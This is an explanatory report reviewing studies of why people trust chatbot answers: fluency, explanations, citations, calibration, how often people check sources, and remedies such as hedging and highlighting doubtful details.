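A hypothetical example shows why customers can't judge a chatbot's knowledge by its fluency. Suppose clerks know the rule 80% of the time, and answer fluently 90% of the time when they know it and 30% of the time when they are guessing. A fluent answer then raises the chance that the clerk knows the rule from 80% to 92%, and a hesitant one lowers it to 36%. If a chatbot has the right rule 80% of the time but always answers fluently, its fluency is no evidence that it is right, and the chance stays at 80%. A customer who judges the chatbot as she would a clerk will put the chance at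 92%.

*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that polished prose used to be an imperfect sign of competence because it took education and editing to produce, but language models now let people produce it with almost no effort. In the paper's experiment with 81 people, participants who saw no indication of the evidence behind a text rated fabrications 6.28 on average and true texts 5.78. These readers had no detectable ability to spot fabrications. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer fabrications.

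### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

Psychologists have another explanation: people are more likely to judge a statement true when it feels easy to process. Reber and Unkelbach (2010) call this subjective ease "processing fluency" in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*. This explanation doesn't require the customer to reason about how much effort an answer took to produce.

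Repetition is the classic way to produce this effect. In a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues, people rated how likely 40 statements were to be true. They later rated another 40 and gave higher ratings to the half they had already heard. Reber and Schwarz got a similar result in 1999 without repetition, by showing people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time and the easy ones more often, regardless of whether the statements were true.

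Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, explains that people notice how easy something feels but not why, so they expect an exercise routine to be harder when its instructions are in a hard-to-read font. To judge a claim carefully, someone might ask whether it fits with what they know, is consistent, has supporting evidence, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. They can also go by how easily they take the claim in, and ease makes a favourable answer to all five questions more likely.

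An invented return policy should be easy to take in, because it resembles real policies the customer has read. Reber and Unkelbach suggest that a statement may feel true because it has a familiar structure, but they note that researchers had hardly tested this. The experiments on colour and repetition also used single sentences of trivia, which are very different from a conversation with a support bot.

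Studies of language models provide more direct but less tightly controlled evidence. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators became worse at recognizing errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Because both qualities increased, it is hard to tell which one misled them. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes people using two assistants for help with software. ChatGPT told one participant to use a "Zigzag" menu option that did not exist, and the participant kept trusting it. With the other assistant, 14 of 16 participants assumed an answer was correct because it was well formatted. A software user can discover that a menu option is missing by looking for it, but the boot buyer has no similar prompt to discover the error unless she thinks to check the shop's terms.

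### What an explanation adds

Cursor's support bot presented its invented one-device rule as a security measure. Chatbots usually add supporting details like this, and several experiments have tested how such details affect trust.

In an early study, *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters getting headline suggestions from AI assistants. The suggestions came with an explanation, a deliberately false explanation or none. People's trust did not differ significantly between the three when they rated responses one at a time. When they ranked responses side by side, they put those with explanations higher and marked down the false explanations. The one-at-a-time ratings are closer to a customer's situation, since she normally sees a single answer. But a headline has no single right answer, and participants reported their trust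 without having to act on it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions that had right answers, about facts, health or law, and mathematics. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of these the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants' confidence in those nine wrong answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 when they accepted a right one.

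For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 308 adults in the United States and told them about a fictional AI system called Theta. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right. Theta's answers, which the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, were wrong half the time, but participants did not know this. An answer could come with an explanation, three sources, both or neither. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could click on the sources but were asked not to search the web.

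| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Had a follow-up question when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether its answer was right or wrong. It also more than halved the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, so people were less likely to discover the mistake. Sources on their own increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten points. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that benefit.

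Even without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, for which the right answer was often surprising and the wrong one sounded more likely. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how explanations and sources change people's behaviour, but weak evidence of how often people accept errors in everyday use.

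Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that skin contains more water than lungs, then put skin at 64% water and lungs at 83%. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had such explanations, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The researchers did not add the contradictions deliberately, and only three questions had them, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

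*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) compared different kinds of explanation. Five groups of 25 high school graduates received mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, together with answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

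| What came with the answer | Accepted when it was right | Accepted when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation arguing that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Only the one-sided explanation increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. Each group judged roughly 100 wrong answers, so the increase is about four judgments and could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this for right answers, but the full reasoning left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. They also calculate "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This was highest for people who saw no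 explanation, at 47.3%, and was 43.9% for those who saw the one-sided explanation. The study adds weak support to Kim's finding. Its more interesting result is that people accepted the fewest errors when they saw arguments on both sides.

A different model wrote the one-sided explanations after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so they couldn't show how R1 had reached its answer. Yet people rated them helpful for understanding how R1 had reached it in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's actual reasoning.

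A student can sometimes find the faulty step in an explanation of a physics problem, but errors in an explanation of a shop's rules are much harder to spot because the rules are arbitrary. A shop could have equally sensible reasons for accepting returns for 45 days or for 14, so a good reason is hardly any evidence of which rule it has. Cursor's false explanation was believable because software companies do sometimes limit the number of devices on a subscription.

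### A model's legal advice against a lawyer's

People may even find a model's advice more convincing than an expert's. For *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 short questions about traffic, planning and property law, based on real ones from a British internet forum. Three lawyers and ChatGPT answered them. People without legal training then rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice.

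In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants did not know who had written the advice. They rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. The other half saw the source above each answer, and their ratings of 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers did not differ significantly. A second experiment hid the source from another 78 people, who also preferred ChatGPT's advice, by 7.08 to 6.82. In a third, 110 people tried to tell the two apart. Given one answer of each kind, they would have picked the lawyer's 59% of the time, a little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

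The preference is small but has held up in two experiments. The researchers did not assess whether the answers were correct, so the result does not mean that people preferred bad advice. Their examples suggest how an expert can come across as less sure. One question was about a father accused of breaking "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer wrote "I presume" and suggested that the notice referred to section 5 of a different law, the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. The lawyer also said it wasn't entirely clear whether the father had been driving a car. The lawyer's hesitation came from knowledge, since only someone who knew the law would have noticed that the name looked wrong.

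These experiments also make it harder to explain trust by ease of reading alone. ChatGPT's advice was shorter, averaging 124 words to the lawyers' 170, but considerably harder to read by a standard readability formula. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complicated language for quality. If so, the advice was persuasive because it sounded like a lawyer's, which fits costly signaling better than processing fluency. The researchers did not test this explanation, and their comparison included only three lawyers' writing.

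### Links, names and places

Customers also judge an answer by what surrounds it, and the evidence is best for links. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw random citations from other people's questions instead of relevant ones.

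People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations inspired less trust than relevant ones, though the researchers report that even these raised trust compared with none. That benefit disappeared when people checked the random citations. Those answers scored 7.55 out of 10 for trust, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations. But people checked citations for only 9.8% of the answers that had them, and checking meant just holding the mouse over a number to see the web address.

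This need not contradict Kim's finding that sources protected people from errors, because the two experiments measured different things. Kim's sources were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who read them could find the right answer, and people clicked on at least one about a quarter of the time. Ding's random links could only improve how an answer looked. A link to the shop's actual returns page therefore helps a customer who opens it, but a customer who doesn't may find a link to any page just as reassuring.

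A human name such as Cursor's "Sam" could make customers trust a reply more by hiding that a machine wrote it. Schneiders and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read the same emails with different supposed authors. The more of the writing they attributed to AI, the less they trusted the email. Ding and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people tend to trust chatbots more when they seem more human. A simple name may also help. *Make It Short and Easy* reports that people place more trust in users with simple usernames, beyond the effect of reputation, though this finding concerns how easy a name is to process, not whether it sounds human. The reaction to Cursor's reply can't show whether the name mattered, because the message also came from the company's support address and gave a reason that matched what the customer was seeing.

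The effect of first-person speech on trust is similarly hard to separate from that of other cues. According to *Plausibility as Failure*, phrases such as "I am sure" significantly increase trust, but they express certainty as well as suggesting a speaker. In the headline experiment, however, some participants said they trusted a response less because the assistant claimed to have thought "long and deeply" about it.

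Customers may also trust an answer more because it appears on the company's own site. The Air Canada ruling treats such trust as reasonable, but the tribunal did not measure how common it is. An experiment could show people the same false refund rule on a shop's site and in a general assistant, then compare how many would mail back a pair of boots in each case.

An AI Overview may also gain authority from its position at the top of the search results. The customer who stayed away from the Viridian Bookshop believed one, but she may have been responding to its position, Google's name or the definite statement that the shop had closed. In interviews for *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a few participants treated the model itself as an authority that would not mislead them, and some doubted their own judgment when it behaved oddly.

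### Is the trust reasonable?

Some of this trust is reasonable. Reber and Unkelbach argue that ease of processing is a reliable sign of truth as long as most of the statements a person meets are true. Chatbots may well meet that condition on simple questions. In the test of Google's AI Overviews, for example, 91% of the answers were correct. Someone who accepted them all would usually be right and save a lot of time.

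In Kim's experiment, people spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they clicked on a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. They were also right more often when they clicked, 60.1% of the time against 49.2%, though people who choose to click may be more careful anyway. Whether checking is worth the extra minute depends on what is at stake. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and a customer values her time at $15 an hour, so a minute costs her 25 cents. If checking always reveals an error, it is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer would cost her more than $5. If it reveals only a third of errors, that threshold rises to $15. She can reasonably trust the chatbot about whether the shop sells bootlaces, but she should check before risking a $90 refund.

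This argument justifies trust in the chatbot's record, which varies by subject. In Saturn's test, chatbots did far worse on questions that combined several tax rules than on simple ones. A customer who judges an answer by how it sounds has no reason to be more careful with the harder questions.

People can learn to stop treating fluency as a sign of truth. Reber and Unkelbach describe an experiment in which the easy-to-read statements in a training phase were all false. Participants then began to judge easy-to-read statements as less likely to be true. But they could learn this because they knew which training statements were false, and customers often don't find out which of a chatbot's answers are false.

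A general warning may not be enough either. In a 1992 experiment by Begg and colleagues, people heard statements from a man and a woman and learned that everything one of them said was false. Later, they were still more likely to judge those false statements true than new ones. A customer who has read that AI can make mistakes might remember the 45 days and forget where the figure came from.

If trusting a chatbot on routine matters is reasonable, telling customers to check everything is poor advice. At an error rate of 5%, someone who spends a minute checking each answer will need about 20 minutes to find one mistake, even if every check works. A company that finds the same mistake in its own chatbot can correct it for everyone who asks. It is also harder for a company to call customers careless for acting on a chatbot's answers if it offers the chatbot because those answers are usually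 good enough to act on.

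## How closely does users' trust follow the accuracy of the answers?

A customer who accepts a chatbot's routine answers and checks the risky ones needs some sense of how likely each answer is to be right. Her confidence may be calibrated, meaning about right on average, without helping her pick out the false answers. For that she needs discrimination, the ability to place more confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

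### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers ask someone how likely each answer is to be right and sort the answers into bins by confidence. Then they compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

N is the total number of answers, and |Bₘ| is the number in bin m. conf(Bₘ) is the average confidence in that bin, and acc(Bₘ) is the share of its answers that were right. The sum runs over all the bins, and perfect calibration gives an ECE of 0.

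Suppose three shoppers judge the same ten answers from a shop's chatbot, six of which are right.

| Shopper | Confidence | ECE | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% in five answers, 60% in the other five | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Ben | 60% in all ten | 0 | 0.50 |
| Cara | 95% in the six right answers, 85% in the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Four of the five answers that Ana is 90% sure of are right, so her confidence in that bin is 10 points too high. Only two of the five that she is 60% sure of are right, so her confidence in that bin is 20 points too high. Each bin holds half the answers, which makes her expected calibration error (ECE) 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. Her ECE would be the same if her confidence were too low by those amounts, because the formula uses only the size of each gap.

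Discrimination is the chance that a right answer picked at random gets more confidence than a wrong one. Statisticians call this the area under the curve, or AUC. Ana's six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. She is more confident in the right answer in 12 pairs, equally confident in both in 10, and less confident in the right one in two. If ties count as half, she scores 17/24, or 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5.

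Ben is perfectly calibrated because he is 60% sure of every answer and 60% of them are right. But he can't tell which four of the ten are false, so he has to check them all or risk relying on a false one. Cara is far too confident in the wrong answers, yet she could catch every one by checking whatever she is less than 90% sure of. Her confidence is more useful than Ben's for deciding what to look up, provided she learns where to set that threshold.

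### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. It used 350 multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and another 350 for Google's PaLM 2, covering ten subjects at levels from high school to professional exams. A small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to 336 trivia questions.

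The researchers measured each model's internal confidence using the probabilities it computed. On a multiple-choice question, this was the probability of the letter the model chose, divided by the total probability of all four letters. On a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

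In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how confident they sounded. All participants were native English speakers in the United States, and each judged 40 answers. "Matched wording" in the table refers to explanations from the second experiment whose wording roughly matched the model's confidence.

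| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o (small) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE: the model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE: people, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: the model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: people, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

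People reading ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities separated the two much better, so participants were missing information that would have helped them. The researchers did not find that people who thought they knew a subject well were any better at judging GPT-3.5's answers about it.

The calibration gap varied more. It was wide on the multiple-choice questions, where people put too much faith in both models, but small on the trivia. Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked similar numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, so the selection included many that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the full question set right but only 55% of the selection, so someone who correctly expected its usual accuracy would have looked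 overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was 51% on the full set and 50% on the selection. It also doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the second experiment, each explanation opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose with each step. The explanations also varied in length. For GPT-3.5's answers, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Across all three models, people were most confident after the long version and least confident after the bare answer. But the extra words didn't help them spot errors, as their discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

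The improvement from matched wording comes from a simulation. Each participant saw a mixture of phrases, regardless of the model's actual confidence, and the researchers later kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match that confidence. For GPT-3.5, "I am sure" counted as a match when confidence was above 75%, and "I am not sure" when it was 65% or less. The researchers chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same ratings, which makes the method look better than it is. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the gains for GPT-3.5 were a little over half as large, but still real. A further experiment with 81 people and differently worded explanations gave similar results.

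Matched wording did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions themselves. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. They had learned which answers to doubt but had no better ones to give. The boot buyer, by contrast, can check the shop's returns page if a chatbot tells her it isn't sure about the 45 days.

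These were quiz questions, and participants' pay didn't depend on how well they judged. But discrimination was also weak when Palod and colleagues paid people for each correct judgment of answers to exam problems from DeepSeek R1, a newer model. When people can only accept or reject, their discrimination is 0.5 plus half the difference between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. It was 0.53 for people who saw the answer alone and at most about 0.60 for those who saw any kind of explanation.

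Newer models' stated confidence may also be a poor guide to their accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88% in answers that were right 79% of the time. Stated confidence can differ from the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used. Overconfidence grew as questions got harder, because accuracy fell faster than stated confidence. A support chatbot that reported its confidence this way would probably mislead customers most about unusual cases, such as a sale item bought abroad, where they most need a warning.

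### What people say about their trust

The consumer organization Which? accompanied its test of AI tools with a September 2025 survey of 4,189 British adults. According to *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, 51% used AI to search the web. Of those, 47% trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, rising to 65% among frequent users. A third of all respondents believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. But when Which? asked about the best time to book flights, a Google AI Overview used a three-year-old Reddit thread.

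Which? calls this a "worrying mismatch" between trust and quality, but the survey alone can't establish one. Trusting a tool to a reasonable extent is sensible if it is usually right, and Which? did not ask people about particular answers. Like Ben, respondents might trust the tool the right amount overall but not know which answers to doubt.

Surveys of shoppers in 2026 found more caution, though they asked different questions. BriefGlance's *The AI Paradox* describes a survey by the e-commerce platform ChannelEngine of 4,500 people in the United States, Britain and other European countries. While 58% had used AI to research products, only 17% were comfortable letting it complete a purchase. ASD Online's *AI Shopping's Two-Tier Future* cites a figure from the research firm Gartner that 11% of American consumers would let AI make purchase decisions for them. But people can believe what an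 assistant says about a product and still not want it to spend their money.

The trade publication RetailWire reports on a study in which 98% of consumers said they look for more information, such as reviews or press coverage, after an AI tool recommends a brand. But people don't always do what they say. Trust is also different from reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is what someone does with an answer. A shopper who distrusts chatbots may still act on an answer from one because the shop is closed and her return period ends at midnight. Another may trust chatbots but read the shop's terms anyway because the sofa cost $2,000. Surveys also depend on people remembering how often they check, and most people would rather describe themselves as careful.

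### What people do with the links

Browsing records suggest much less checking. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the web use of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages and on an ordinary search result in 8%, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

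The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Pew ran the searches again in April to see what the pages contained, and counted a click on a source only if it led to one of the first three sources cited in the April summary. It would therefore have missed clicks on links that had changed since March. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which gives the same click rates, acknowledges that comparing pages with and without summaries doesn't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google is more likely to show a summary when someone types a question, and a question may need fewer clicks to answer even without one.

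A usability study found higher click rates, with 19% of phone users and 7.4% of desktop users clicking on a cited source, according to Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google's AI Overviews*. These are shares of people, not page visits, and people may be more diligent when a researcher is watching. The technology news site The Decoder reports that, in what appears to be the same study, users opened a second source to verify the information in 38% of sessions. Many went to Reddit, YouTube or other forums. Counting only clicks on cited sources therefore misses a good deal of checking, although a forum is a poor place to confirm a shop's current terms.

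ChatGPT sends people to other websites even less often than Google does. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) studied the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. They found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% never followed a link from it, compared with 9.6% for Google. Part of the difference comes from what people use ChatGPT for. Someone who wants help with a cover letter has no source to open, and some answers involve no web search. The researchers also couldn't trace a visit to ChatGPT if the user typed the site's address into the browser. OpenAI was still introducing web search in ChatGPT during the study, so habits may have changed.

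Low click rates don't by themselves prove over-reliance. If an AI Overview correctly says that a shop closes at six, the user gains nothing by opening the shop's website. To judge whether people check sensibly, researchers would need to know whether they do so more often when the answer is wrong, and none of these records show that.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

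Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and much less on the answer itself. Some people checked everything and others checked nothing. If half of a shop's customers check every answer and the other half check none, together they check half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so their checking is unrelated to accuracy. People who consulted another AI tool tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

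### Rejecting a product and doubting a fact

Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggested. These rejections do not necessarily show distrust, since people also decline most of what a human salesperson shows them. A shopper can believe everything the assistant told her about a coat's return period and still reject the coat because it is the wrong colour or costs too much.

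The same caution applies to a survey of 2,000 British and American consumers for Nosto, which sells shopping software. Home of Direct Commerce's *7 in 10 consumers give up on AI shopping tools* reports that 69% of those who had received irrelevant suggestions, an error anyone can recognize, had given up on an assistant and searched elsewhere.

People seem less resistant to errors in descriptions. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* covers a study in which reading AI summaries of product reviews made people more likely to buy, although the models had changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell that the reviewers were less enthusiastic.

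### Who trusts too much, and who too little

Some people reject good answers. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who always checked assumed, wrongly, that the questions were too hard for the chatbot. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency among experts. In its two trivia tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams and chose teammates from 16 AI systems, whose accuracy ranged from about 30% to 80%.

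On some questions, the teams gave their own answer before they saw their two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations. They then agreed on a final answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to replace a wrong answer with a correct one from an AI, and they abandoned a right answer for a wrong AI suggestion at a rate of 1.7%. When the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's confidence score was almost useless for deciding who was right.

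The failure rate rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. Gor and colleagues count these failures as under-reliance, because the team ignored a correct suggestion. They could equally count as over-reliance on the AI that agreed with the team. A customer who wrongly believes she has 45 days to return her boots is in much the same position when a chatbot agrees with her.

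On other questions, an AI could buzz in and answer for the team without consulting anyone. A wrong answer could cost points, and the team could mute the AI for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But 73% of the decisions to mute came too late, often after the AI had lost points, while 18% came too early. The same players therefore tended to trust an AI for too long when it acted alone, and sometimes trusted it too little when they could compare its answer with their own.

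A customer asking about a refund usually has no answer of her own to compare with the chatbot's. She is more like the people in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, who mostly went along with the model and overestimated its accuracy. People asking about rules they don't know are probably more likely to trust a chatbot too much than too little. Too little trust seems more likely among experts and people already suspicious of chatbots, who at the least lose time confirming correct answers. Being young or skilled with technology may not protect people from trusting too much. The Decoder reports that users with higher digital literacy were more likely to treat AI answers as final, and that half of those aged 25 to 34 looked no further. But Yazan and colleagues found that people who understood chatbots better did better when the chatbot was wrong. The findings may differ because being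 comfortable with technology is not the same as knowing how chatbots fail.

### Whether experience corrects trust

The trivia players' error rate on questions they discussed with the AIs fell from 28% to 18% as they played more rounds. They had unusually good conditions for learning, because the score quickly showed whether an answer was right and they saw the same AI systems repeatedly.

People also lower their trust when they discover a false answer. *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Abbas, Junaid and Smerat, published in August 2026, with 590 consumers in 15 European countries. Each read a scenario in which an AI assistant gave either accurate or false advice about a product. Those who read false advice rated how badly the assistant had failed their expectations at 4.48 on average, compared with 2.18 for those who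 read accurate advice. Participants who felt more let down also reported being more skeptical and adjusting their trust more, which went with weaker intentions to use the assistant again or buy the product.

Only the scenario was randomly assigned, so the experiment is strong evidence that false advice disappointed people but weaker evidence for the steps that followed. Participants also said what they would do but didn't have to do it. They had to recognize that the advice was false to feel let down, which a real customer often can't do.

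Trust may depend more on what happens after people take the advice than on whether the advice was accurate. In *AI Hallucinations in Tourism*, Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026) showed 1,004 students at a Spanish university a ChatGPT plan for a trip to Barcelona. About half also read that one recommended restaurant did not exist and that a suggested route was inadvisable. This group rated ChatGPT's accuracy 3.93 out of 7, against 4.53 for the others. The errors reduced trust, which in turn reduced the intention to follow the plan, but they had no significant direct effect on that intention.

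In a second experiment, 241 students also read how the trip had turned out. Their willingness to follow the plan averaged 4.94 after a good outcome and 3.33 after a bad one. The paper calls an interaction between errors and outcomes significant, but reports a p-value of 0.183, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The effect of the outcome itself is much clearer. If people judge advice by how things turn out, a false answer that happens to do no harm will hardly reduce their trust.

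*Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) reports a survey in which some people regretted following AI advice on what to buy. Shoppers can discover bad advice when the product disappoints them, but a customer may never learn that a chatbot misstated a rule.

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot 100 questions and ten of the answers are false. If she discovers only two of the errors, she will have seen an error rate of 2%. Being 98% confident in its answers would be reasonable given what she knows, but eight points too high. More use will not correct her overconfidence as long as the other errors stay hidden. This could help explain why frequent users in the Which? survey trusted AI more, though people who trust it are also more likely to use it often.

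Experience may also teach users to check generous answers but not refusals. They discover false promises more often than false refusals, so they may go on believing a chatbot that tells them they can't have a refund.

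## What helps users and companies catch false answers?

Customers seldom learn from experience which answers were false, so they need a sign that a particular answer is doubtful, or the company has to stop the false answer before they see it. In experiments, marking doubtful details, hedging and showing the source text have all helped people catch errors, though many still accepted false answers. The evidence for general disclaimers is weaker.

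### Marking the doubtful number

The experiments closest to real shopping date from spring 2023. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between pairs of SUVs. The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

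People using the AI tool took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those using the search engine. On the first four pairs, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% and 92%. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, and the AI tool tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller. Only 47% of the AI tool group chose correctly on that pair, compared with 93% of the search engine group. Afterwards, both groups rated their tools equally reliable.

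In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool built on GPT-3. For one group, the software coloured each measurement green if the model had given that number a probability above 50%, and red otherwise. A second group saw only the red marks, and a third saw no colours. On a misleading pair, accuracy was 26% without colours, 53% with red marks alone and 58% with both.

The colours worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those who began by asking for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question about the misleading pair, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw none. People who saw colours asked such questions less often when the tool was right, with only 5 of 24 doing so on the previous pair.

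The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the misleading pair, so asking again usually brought the right number. A shop's chatbot might repeat the false rule when asked again. Even in the study's favourable conditions, more than four in ten people who saw colours chose the wrong car.

Colouring an answer by the model's probabilities should help customers spot an invented rule, because a model with no information about a shop ought to spread its probability over several return periods. The colours would help little if the shop's returns page is outdated. A model copying "45 days" from that page could give the number a very high probability, and the customer would see the false rule in green, which suggests it is reliable.

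Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a weaker result from highlighting. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law school admission test and to count the contents of jars in two photographs. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Of the three remedies tested, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on how much people relied on the advice. The researchers had chosen questions that were hard to look up, so a highlight gave people a reason to doubt the advice but no easy way to check it, whereas the car buyers could ask again.

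### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people in September 2023. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional "AI system A", whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half the answers were wrong. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Others saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

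| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised users' overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, about the same as that of people who had no AI answers and mostly searched the web themselves. The hedges therefore roughly cancelled the harm this unreliable system did. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance.

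People who saw first-person hedges were right 52% of the time when the system hedged a wrong answer and 44% when it didn't. Hedging a right answer lowered their accuracy only from 92% to 89%. But they were less inclined to use the system again, which gives a company a commercial reason to leave hedges out.

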